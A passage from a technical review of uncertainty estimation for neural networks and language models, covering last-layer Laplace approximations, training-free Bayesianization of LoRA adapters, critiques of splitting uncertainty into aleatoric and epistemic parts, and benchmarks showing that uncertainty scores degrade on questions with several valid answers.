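They don't explain the near-zero value, but a large vocabulary and a confident model would produce it. If a model gives 99% probability to one token and divides the rest equally among 99,999 others, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 for the most likely token and about 0.0000001 for each of the others. These factors add up to only about 0.02 over the whole vocabulary, and their sum could not exceed 1 even if the model gave every token the same probability, so the average entry of the matrix is tiny.

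Without the Fisher matrix, only the prior remains, and the variance becomes ‖φ‖²/λ. The direction of φ no longer matters, so the inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same variance. Llama also normalises its features before the last layer, so their lengths differ little. The variances then carry almost no information about which text the model has seen. A smaller λ, or summing over millions of tokens instead of averaging, might fix the estimate, so this failure doesn't rule out the approach for language models.

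### Where last-layer variances help

The approach has worked better on embedding models, which map texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to three of these models. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.063–0.077 to 0.036–0.043. Lowering every confidence score by the right amount could also have this effect, so better calibration alone doesn't show that the variances identify missing knowledge.

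In a second, more informative experiment, Lim and colleagues combined models specialised in different languages, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance for a given query. The search-ranking score was 59.65%, compared with 48.45% when all models had equal weight. The Arabic and Chinese models received more weight on queries in their own languages. The variances therefore contained some information about which languages each model had learned, at least when comparing models on the same query.

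*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) has the best comparison for language models. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model. The Laplace approximation was then applied either to all the adapted layers or to the last layer only. The tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which largely avoids the vocabulary problem. The first row below averages the results for six tasks, each tested with a model fine-tuned on that task. For the other rows, the model was fine-tuned on a different set of science questions.

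| Test | No Laplace | Last layer | All adapted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuning tasks, calibration error | 12.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Two other school science sets, calibration error | 9.6% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| College chemistry, average loss | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| College physics, average loss | 1.61 | 1.46 | 1.20 |

Applying the method to only the last layer gave about 90% of the improvement from applying it to all the adapted layers on the fine-tuning tasks, but only a little over a third on the unfamiliar tests. For chemistry and physics, the last-layer loss was still above 1.39, the loss from giving four options equal probability. We would expect this from the Swahili example, since uncertainty in the lower layers should matter most when the questions differ from those used in training.

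Xiang and colleagues blame part of the problem on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common type of adapter. They found that the change it makes to a weight matrix tends to lie almost entirely along a single direction, and argue that this makes the features of different inputs more similar. They therefore use PoLAR, an existing type of adapter that keeps its directions perpendicular. But the original weights still contribute to the features, so even a nearly one-directional change to the weights doesn't prove that the features have collapsed.

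### Widening the noise until performance changes

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 8, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that computing the exact Hessian for the adapter is infeasible. The Laplace method for LoRA therefore relies on further approximations and must compute gradients at prediction time.

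Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid gradients altogether in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*. Their method, TFB, takes a finished adapter and searches for the most noise it can tolerate:

1. Split B into r perpendicular directions with strengths d₁ to d_r, and rewrite A to match, so that the product BA stays the same.
2. Choose a width σ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to each entry in row i of the new A. Multiplying by B restores the factor dᵢ, so the noise in the full weight matrix has the same width σ in all r directions.
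3. Measure the average loss on 500 "anchor" examples, normally from the fine-tuning data, and compare it with the loss without noise.
4. If the loss has changed by less than 0.3%, try a larger σ. Otherwise, try a smaller one. Five rounds of this search start from a range of 0.001 to 0.015.
5. Apply the chosen σ to every adapted layer and average the predictions of ten noisy models.

The table shows the calibration error of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with and without TFB. The science tests used a model fine-tuned on a different set of science questions. The last two columns each show results with one part of the search changed. In one, the anchor examples come from test data. In the other, the search allows 1% of the model's answers to change instead of limiting the loss.

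| Test | No noise | TFB | TFB, test-data anchor | TFB, answer-change limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuning tasks, average | 12.1% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 14.5% | 6.5% | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.8% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| College chemistry | 32.5% | 14.6% | 29.7% | 23.6% |
| College physics | 38.4% | 19.7% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

TFB improved calibration in every row. The standard search roughly halved the calibration error on chemistry and physics, but most of that gain disappeared when the anchor examples came from test data. Shi and colleagues call the effect of the anchor's source negligible. That description is fair for the fine-tuning tasks and for the two other adapters they tried, but not for this adapter on unfamiliar subjects.

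They also tried adding the noise only to the last layer. On a combination of the six tasks, calibration error was 4.74% without noise, 1.05% with noise in all the adapted layers and 1.14% with noise in the last layer. Drawing 100 noisy last layers instead of ten reduced the last-layer error to 0.92%, in slightly less time than ten runs of the full method. But when Xiang and colleagues retested both versions on the six tasks separately, the average error was 7.0% for the last-layer version and 4.7% for the full one.

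### Is the widest harmless noise a posterior width?

Shi and colleagues defend the Bayesian interpretation with a theorem about variational inference, which approximates a posterior by choosing the best member of a simple family of distributions. In a generalised version, the best σ minimises

average loss(σ) + λ KL(noisy weights ‖ prior)

where λ now sets the importance of staying close to the prior. The theorem says that for every positive λ, some tolerance exists at which TFB would choose the same σ. It assumes that the loss is a convex function of σ up to some limit. The prior must be a Gaussian centred on the fine-tuned weights, with a standard deviation above that limit. Centring it there is unusual, because a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the data that produced those weights.

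A larger problem is that the theorem guarantees that a matching tolerance exists but doesn't show that 0.3% is the right one. Ordinary variational inference uses λ = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For a single noisy weight with a broad prior, the best noise variance σ² is then 1/(Nc), where c is the curvature of the average loss. This noise raises the average loss by cσ²/2 = 1/(2N), which is 0.005 for 100 examples and 0.00005 for 10,000. To recover the posterior width, the tolerance must therefore shrink as the number of examples grows, but TFB keeps it at the same percentage of the loss.

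TFB's noise widths fit this objection. Two of the tasks are smaller and larger versions of Winogrande, a commonsense test, with 640 and 2,258 training examples. If the variance fell in proportion to 1/N, the width, which is a standard deviation, would be 1.9 times smaller for the larger version. TFB's width was 0.0045 for the smaller version and 0.0044 for the larger. With another kind of adapter, it rose from 0.0058 to 0.0063. The adapters for the two versions were trained separately, so this isn't a controlled test, but the widths show no sign of narrowing with more data.

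In the main experiments, the anchor labels were also the adapter's own answers before any noise was added. The search therefore measures how much noise the model can tolerate before its answers change. If the model confidently mistranslates *kichwa* as "tail", the search limits the noise to preserve that answer, just as it would for a correct one.

Shi and colleagues also illustrate TFB on a small network fitted to points from a cubic curve, with inputs between −4 and 4. The predictions vary little where the data are dense and more outside the data's range, as a posterior's should. But equal noise in every weight can produce this pattern regardless of where the data lie. For a straight line a + bx, independent noise of variance σ² in both a and b gives a prediction variance of σ²(1 + x²), which is always smallest at x = 0. If all the data lay near x = 10, a posterior with a broad prior would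 have its smallest prediction variance near 10, but the noise would still produce the smallest variance at 0. The cubic example can't show this difference because its data are centred on 0.

The shape of the noise made little difference to calibration either. One adapter had an average calibration error of 9.1% on the six tasks without noise, and adding noise reduced it to between 4.4% and 5.3%, depending on which of three shapes was used. TFB is useful for correcting overconfidence after fine-tuning, but these results don't identify one shape as the posterior.

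### What an adapter leaves out

Even an exact posterior over the adapter would cover only what fine-tuning changed. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that Bayesian LoRA methods represent uncertainty in the added weights without keeping a posterior over the rest of the model. Uncertainty about the adapter alone can be the right target when a system's errors come mainly from having too few examples of a new task.

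But a language model learns most of its facts and vocabulary before fine-tuning. Suppose its pre-training text contained no Swahili, and someone then fine-tunes it on a million science questions in English. The adapter's posterior would become very narrow in the directions that those questions determine, but the questions would give the model no information about *kichwa*. Adapter noise might still change its answer to the Swahili question, but the size of the change would reflect sensitivity to the noise, as it does with noise in the activations.

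## Can a formula split total uncertainty into ignorance and chance?

None of the methods described so far gives good reason to think that its altered models are the ones the training data leave plausible. If we could draw models from the exact posterior, the standard formula would split their predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information would still not measure ignorance.

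### Five beliefs about a coin

A set of plausible models amounts to a belief about the right probability for each answer. Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of ignorance should have, and check how mutual information changes with this belief. The table applies their test cases to a coin that may be weighted. Entropies are in nats, and the last column gives the variance of the probability of heads.

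| Belief about the probability of heads | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted might consider every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues treat this as complete ignorance, so they expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.193. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 for someone who knows that the coin has the same face on both sides but not which face, even though that person knows much more about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information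 measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

A defender can reply that mutual information correctly measures something else, namely how much learning the true probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. Learning a coin's exact weighting would usually leave the next toss hard to predict. If a coin has the same face on both sides, learning which face it is would remove all uncertainty about the toss. Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, so the disagreement is about whether "epistemic uncertainty" should mean ignorance of the probabilities or the part of the uncertainty about the answer that this ignorance causes.

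They also object that mutual information changes when a belief moves without becoming wider or narrower. The last two rows of the table each cover a range of 0.4, but their mutual information differs slightly (0.027 and 0.030). The paper reports a larger difference in the same direction (0.04 and 0.08 bits), but direct calculation doesn't reproduce those values.

Another of their objections, that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average, appears to be mistaken. Entropy is concave, so spreading the probabilities out lowers the expected entropy while the total entropy stays the same, and mutual information must rise. Their example compares a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 with one spread evenly from 0 to 1. These beliefs have different averages, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

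### Why the parts may not add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be treated as the sum of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) and chance (aleatoric uncertainty). Before the first toss of a coin, a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin is fair. The difference could then be only a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

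The entropy formula avoids this result by assigning 0.500 nats to chance before anyone has tossed the coin. The true value could be anything from 0, for a coin with two identical faces, to 0.693, for a fair coin. The "aleatoric" part is therefore the learner's estimate of how much chance is involved, and its accuracy depends on what the learner knows.

Their experiments show the same dependence. They trained image and tabular classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available data. More training data doesn't change how ambiguous the test cases are, but the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data increased in three of four set-ups. These experiments used small ensembles and Laplace approximations, so poor approximations to the posterior may have caused part of the fall.

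### A variance for each answer

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, a group that overlaps with Wimmer's, propose using variance instead. They turn each possible answer into a yes-or-no question and define the parts by the loss a predictor must expect:

1. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that the learner can achieve with its current belief.
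2. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the learner could see the true probability before predicting.
3. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the extra loss caused by not knowing the true probability.

With logarithmic loss, this gives entropy and mutual information for each answer. With squared error, it gives

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + Var(q)

where q is a plausible probability for the answer and m is the average of q. The final term is the epistemic part. Adding up the terms over all the answers gives overall scores, but the separate values are useful too. For one medical scan, an ensemble had little uncertainty of either kind about melanoma and much more about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could therefore pay experts to label more examples of only those two diseases.

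The variance doesn't change when a belief moves without changing its width, so the last two rows of the coin table now get the same score. The aleatoric part also improves on expected entropy because it always rises when the belief moves towards equal probabilities. But someone who knows nothing about the weighting still scores only a third as high as someone who knows the coin has two identical faces. The total still depends only on the averaged prediction, so it is the same for both people.

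It isn't obvious that the score should stay the same when all the predicted probabilities shift by the same amount. Suppose two models put the risk of a disease at 49% and 51%, and two others put it at 0.1% and 2.1%. The variance is 0.0001 in both cases, but mutual information is about 28 times as high in the second, because confusing a tiny risk with one 21 times as large can greatly increase logarithmic loss. The choice between variance and mutual information therefore depends on which errors matter.

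The choice between variance and mutual information has made little difference in practice. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and tested whether the epistemic scores were higher for images from a different dataset. Across four pairs of datasets, the AUROCs for the two measures differed by at most 0.013.

### The two parts on ImageNet

If the formula separates two kinds of uncertainty, its two scores should often be highest for different inputs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They further trained the same pretrained network with each of 18 uncertainty methods. Twelve of these, including an ensemble of five networks, give several predictions for each image, so the formula applies to them.

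For all 12 methods, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both scores rank the images identically. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, lowered the correlations only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, 11 of the 12 methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the methods' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human labellers, which they treated as the true aleatoric uncertainty. These correlations were at most 0.45. Noise in the human votes lowers them, so the true figures may be somewhat higher, but they would have to be much higher to explain correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

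They also tested each score on the task meant for the other. The aleatoric score was almost always better than the epistemic score at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic score was notably good at predicting where human labellers disagreed. If the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were accurate, each score should have done clearly better on its own task.

The approximation used earlier for GAPA suggests one reason for the high correlation. With two possible answers and models that differ only slightly, mutual information is about p(1 − p)v/2, where v is the variance of the log-odds. Both this value and entropy rise as p approaches 0.5. If v is similar for most images, both scores mainly reflect how close the average prediction is to 50%. They can diverge only if the models disagree much more on some images than their confidence would suggest. A high correlation could therefore come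 from the formula, from models that are too alike, or from both.

The researchers did find a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. But their version of the distance had been tuned on corrupted images like those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

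### What later studies found

Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method for each kind of uncertainty, but the rank correlation between the two estimates still reached 0.91 for one of its models. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of object tracking in video, found a correlation of 0.048. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with aleatoric uncertainty. Better evidence from the study is that its epistemic score fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the model grew, while the aleatoric score depended mostly on the dataset.

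Training on human disagreement may help separate the aleatoric and epistemic scores. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gave a text classifier a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty. Removing this output lowered the correlation used to grade the aleatoric estimate from 0.785 to 0.356, while the correlation for the epistemic estimate stayed the same. The separation therefore came from extra supervision, which a formula applied to a finished model doesn't use.

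None of these studies had the true values of the two uncertainties. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created 13 datasets for which they could compute those values, and tested 17 methods on them. They took the inputs from real tables of data but generated the target values from known random processes. Most of the methods' epistemic scores followed the spread of the plausible functions but did not reflect systematic error in the model's predictions. The entropy formula is still in common use. For example, *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark, applies it to ensembles of ten networks.

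### Does the two-way division suit a conversation?

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that separate aleatoric and epistemic scores, though useful for structured tasks such as classification, don't suit a language model that can converse with its user. Uncertainty from an unclear question looks irreducible until the user explains what they meant. Uncertainty that looked like missing knowledge may turn out to be irreducible if a search finds nothing that settles the question. They would rather study how a system can detect missing details, ask follow-up questions and describe its uncertainty in words.

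Even in a fixed task, "irreducible" can have two meanings. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will never remove the error. Some researchers therefore count that error as aleatoric, while others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision someone has to make. A loss function measures how bad each outcome would be, and uncertainty is the loss the decision-maker expects from the best action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data should lower this expected loss. Entropy is the right measure of total uncertainty when the action is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic, but other decisions call for other measures.

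Suppose two equally plausible models give "head" a probability of 0.9 and 0.6 as the meaning of *kichwa*. Their mutual information is 0.063 nats. But if the task is to pick one meaning, and every wrong choice is equally bad, "head" is the best choice under both models. Learning which model is right wouldn't change the choice, so for this decision it would reduce none of the uncertainty.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* keeps the word "epistemic" but applies it to any uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce. The experiment could be changing the model's weights, adding a document to the prompt or asking the user a question. Whether uncertainty is epistemic then depends on what the system can do.

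### A separate part for unclear questions

For example, suppose there are two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. A user asks whether "the coin" will land heads, and is equally likely to mean either. A model with full information about both coins should give heads a probability of 75%, and this prediction has an entropy of 0.562 nats. If the user says which coin they mean, the entropy becomes 0.693 for the fair coin or 0 for the two-headed one, an average of 0.347. Asking which coin they mean therefore reduces the entropy by 0.216 nats on average.

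Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, have a frozen model write several clarified versions of a question and then answer each one. They use a different entropy that accounts for how similar the answers are, but divide it the same way. They call the part that clarification removes "aleatoric", because it comes from the question, and the rest "epistemic". In the coin example, the remaining 0.347 nats would count as epistemic, even though the model has nothing left to learn.

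Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, make this objection in general form. They divide the total into three parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(p_θ,z) + average of KL(p_θ,z ‖ p_θ) + I(y; θ)

Here z is what the user might have meant, p_θ,z is a model's prediction given z, and p_θ is its prediction without z. The terms on the right are residual aleatoric uncertainty, specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. The first two add up to the expected entropy in the standard formula, and the specification term is zero when the question is clear. For the two coins, the terms are 0.347, 0.216 and 0.

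Walha and colleagues call the 0.216 nats aleatoric, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* would call it epistemic, and Vashurin and colleagues give it a separate name. All three agree on how large it is and that the model should ask the user to clarify. Walha and colleagues' labels also work if every clarified question has exactly one right answer, because any spread left after clarification must then come from missing knowledge.

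Vashurin and colleagues used ensembles of language models to test whether their new term could detect unclear questions. One dataset paired 1,000 complete questions with damaged versions. The other, AmbigQA, contained 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. The table shows the range of AUROCs across three ensembles.

| Score | Damaged questions | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
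| Residual aleatoric uncertainty | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Expected entropy, no clarifications | 0.74–0.77 | 0.49–0.51 |

The new term did clearly better on AmbigQA. On the damaged questions, it did only slightly better than ordinary expected entropy, which doesn't require generating clarifications. Of the three parts, residual aleatoric uncertainty best predicted errors on familiar kinds of data. These results support separating uncertainty caused by unclear questions from other uncertainty, but they don't test whether the epistemic term measures missing knowledge.

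### Why an imperfect split can still be useful

Mutual information has been most successful in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. It is symmetric, so I(y; θ) is also how much the learner should expect to learn about the weights θ from seeing the answer y. In the earlier example, the fair coin and *kichwa* had the same entropy, but only *kichwa* had any mutual information. A system that chooses examples by mutual information therefore won't spend money on labelling coin tosses.

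Mutual information doesn't have to measure ignorance accurately to be useful for choosing data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes it as an approximate measure of how much one more label will reduce uncertainty about the weights. It isn't ideal when the goal is better predictions, because some information about the weights has little effect on the predictions that matter.

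The system also needs only a good ranking, which the formula's flaws may not disturb much. Moving the belief about the coin changed its mutual information by 0.003 nats, while a fair coin and a coin with two identical faces differed by 0.693 nats. But the split is useful only if its ranking differs from the one entropy gives. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, as some did on ImageNet, the split may rank cases well without adding any information beyond total uncertainty.

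### A bad formula or a bad set of models

Wizgall and colleagues make it possible to separate errors in the formula from errors in the models supplied to it. They distinguish the posterior that a method uses from the reference posterior, which follows from the data and the process that really produced them. For squared error, the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is

variance of the reference posterior + (prediction − mean of the reference posterior)²

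Suppose the reference posterior for a journey time has a mean of 12 minutes and a variance of 1. A model predicts 10 minutes, and its own posterior has a variance of 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is the reference variance plus the squared difference between the prediction and the reference mean, or 1 + 2² = 5, but the method reports 0.5. With the exact posterior, the prediction would be 12, the squared difference would be 0, and the method would correctly report 1. The error in this example therefore comes entirely from the set of models and not from the formula.

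A better formula doesn't help when all the models in a set make the same mistake. If their predictions are identical, the variance and the mutual information are both 0.

The experiments also suggest that the choice of models matters more than the choice of formula. When Sale and colleagues changed the formula but kept the same ensembles, the results hardly changed. Wimmer and colleagues used one formula with different models, training classifiers on rectangles and then testing them on irregular polygons. Both the aleatoric and the epistemic scores rose with an ensemble, but with a Laplace approximation almost all the increase was epistemic, and total uncertainty was about five times as high as with the ensemble.

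The same distinction applies to the post hoc methods for language models. Grünefeld and colleagues chose the variance split because of Wimmer's objections, while *TokUR* uses the standard entropy formula. Neither formula corrects for using a set of models whose spread wasn't determined by the training data.

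## What happens to the scores when a question has several right answers?

A score that measures missing knowledge should not rise merely because a question has several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues examined whether scores meet this requirement, using theorems about entropy and mutual information and two datasets with estimates of the true answer distribution p* for each question. The estimates let them compute the gap KL(p*‖p) between p* and the model's prediction p. They focus on ambiguity that no clarification could resolve, as in the question about diabetes drugs.

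### Why entropy works when one answer is right

With one right answer, the gap is −log of the probability the model gives it, and high entropy guarantees a large gap. If a question has two possible answers and the prediction has an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, the more probable answer has a probability of at most 0.8. The right answer can't have more than that, so the gap is at least −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223 nats. This minimum shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, the same entropy allows a top probability of about 0.91, so the gap could be as small as 0.094 nats.

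Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small gap, because a model can be confidently wrong, but a low average loss limits how often this can happen. An entropy of at most 0.056 nats means that one answer has at least 99% of the probability. If a different answer is right, the loss on that question is at least −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the average loss over all questions is 0.2, these confident errors can make up at most 0.2/4.6, or 4.3%, of the questions, even if they account for all of the loss. If the model is this confident on 80% of questions, at most 5.4% of its confident answers are wrong.

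This guarantee weakens as the average loss rises. With an average loss of 2, it would allow 54% of the confident answers to be wrong, so it is of little use on questions that are hard for a model.

Similar reasoning applies to mutual information. It can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when it is high, the gap must also be large. Low mutual information indicates a small gap only if the individual models are accurate. For example, three models that all give 0.5/0.5 for *kichwa* have zero mutual information but a gap of 0.693.

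### Why no function of the answers can separate ignorance from chance

These guarantees disappear once the truth can be any distribution. The fair coin and *kichwa* are an example: a prediction of 0.5/0.5 has a gap of 0 for one and 0.693 for the other, but a score computed only from the prediction is the same for both. Tomov and colleagues prove that this happens for every prediction:

1. Take any prediction p over K answers, and any score f(p).
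2. If the truth equals p, the gap is 0.
3. If the only right answer is the one p makes least likely, that answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so the gap is at least log K.
4. The prediction is the same in both cases, so f(p) is the same too.

The argument covers semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer and any other quantity calculated from p, however many samples it uses.

The proof shows that both truths are possible, but not that they are equally common. If we know that every question has one right answer, entropy is informative again. It is also informative if we know that every question has two equally good answers, but then lower entropy means a larger gap, as the last column shows. Entropies and gaps are in nats.

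| Prediction | Entropy | Gap if the truth is 1/0 | Gap if the truth is 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 1.614 |

The trouble, as the researchers say in an appendix, is not ambiguity itself but not knowing how much of it a question has.

### Estimating the truth from Wikipedia

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues adapted two collections of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, into MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). They used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite each question to ask for exactly one answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

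The researchers then searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this gave 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the estimated p* is roughly 35%, 36% and 28%. They discarded a question if any of its answers had no matching passages.

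As a check, they repeated the counts on two large collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions was between 0.05 and 0.10, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.693. The models' average gap was smaller on questions whose facts Wikipedia mentions more often, as we would expect if the gap reflects knowledge.

The paper estimates p by drawing 30 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. It assigns a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer that never appeared.

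### How far the scores fell

The researchers graded each score by its concordance with the gap. Concordance is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger gap. It is interpreted like AUROC but doesn't require dividing the questions into positive and negative cases. The test without ambiguity used TriviaQA. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B.

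| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| SAR (sampling, weighted by relevance) | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

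Across six models, no score exceeded 0.65 on MAQA* or 0.67 on AmbigQA*. "Near-random" fairly describes most of the MAQA* results but is too harsh for some on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. Iterative prompting, which feeds the model one of its own answers, was designed for questions with several answers but did no better than the other methods.

Concordance kept falling as ambiguity increased. For the most ambiguous questions, the concordance of several scores fell below 0.5, meaning that a higher score went with a smaller gap. The table of predictions above explains this reversal. When several answers should have similar probabilities, a model that spreads its probability is closer to the true distribution than one that puts nearly all of it on a single answer.

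Larger models were affected more. For semantic entropy with Gemma 3, concordance on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-weight model to 0.93 with the 27-billion-weight model, but on MAQA* it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The researchers suggest that small models often know none of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their entropy does reflect ignorance. The different answers a large model gives are more often valid.

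The impossibility proof doesn't apply to the probes, because they predict the gap from the model's activations just before it answers, not from p. Tomov and colleagues conclude that the activations hold no information about the gap beyond what p contains, but results in their appendix cast doubt on this. When the task was to separate gaps above log 2 from smaller ones, probes of Gemma 3-12B had an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA*, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA*, semantic entropy did better (0.75, compared with at most 0.69 for the probes). Each MAQA* probe also had only about 312 training examples, because the probes were trained with three-fold cross-validation on 468 questions, so a larger dataset might produce better ones.

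### Is distance from the word counts really ignorance?

Agreement between Wikipedia and other text collections shows that the counts are stable, but not that they are the right ground truth. One question in AmbigQA* asks for a princess in *Frozen*, and the estimated true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. Both answers are correct, and the percentages measure how often Wikipedia mentions each fact.

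The researchers argue in defence that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text. But the way text mentions a fact need not match the way people answer a question about it, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the frequencies in the text as data grow. The benchmark *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions with exactly known probabilities.

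Errors in the estimated truth, p*, would also push every score's concordance towards 0.5. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in small counts, semantic entropy's concordance for Gemma 3-12B fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. They take this as further support for their conclusion. However, the adjustment moves p* towards equal shares whatever the model predicts, so it could lower a good score's concordance too.

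A deeper objection is that the gap treats a model's preference among correct answers as ignorance. Suppose a model knows all three components of the fire triangle but always answers "oxygen". Its answers are all correct, but its gap is about 2.2 nats, roughly the same as for a model that gives insulin only an 11% chance of being the hormone missing in type 1 diabetes. Most of the 2.2 nats also comes from the probability of 0.01 assigned to the answers that never appeared. Using 0.001 instead would raise the gap to about 3.9, and 30 samples are too few to show which probability is more accurate.

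Instruction-tuned models, the kind people actually use, gave only one answer to most of the questions, and their average gaps were much larger than those of the base models. Giving only one answer may be a serious failure when someone is choosing between diabetes drugs, but it isn't one when someone has asked for a single component of the fire triangle.

### Results when any correct answer counts

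Other researchers have used a less demanding test, which is whether a score predicts that the model's answer is wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) introduces 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single right answer and another that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Human annotators checked every question. The paper rates each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers first works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes all the wrong answers before any right ones.

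Averaged over five models, semantic entropy's PRR fell from 0.589 to 0.429 when several answers were acceptable. All 16 methods got worse, though none fell to the level of chance. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how the decline happens, using a larger dataset called MACE. It contains 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, all written from the same templates. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The confidence of Llama-3.1-8B fell by only about a third as much, which fits the finding that larger models are affected more.

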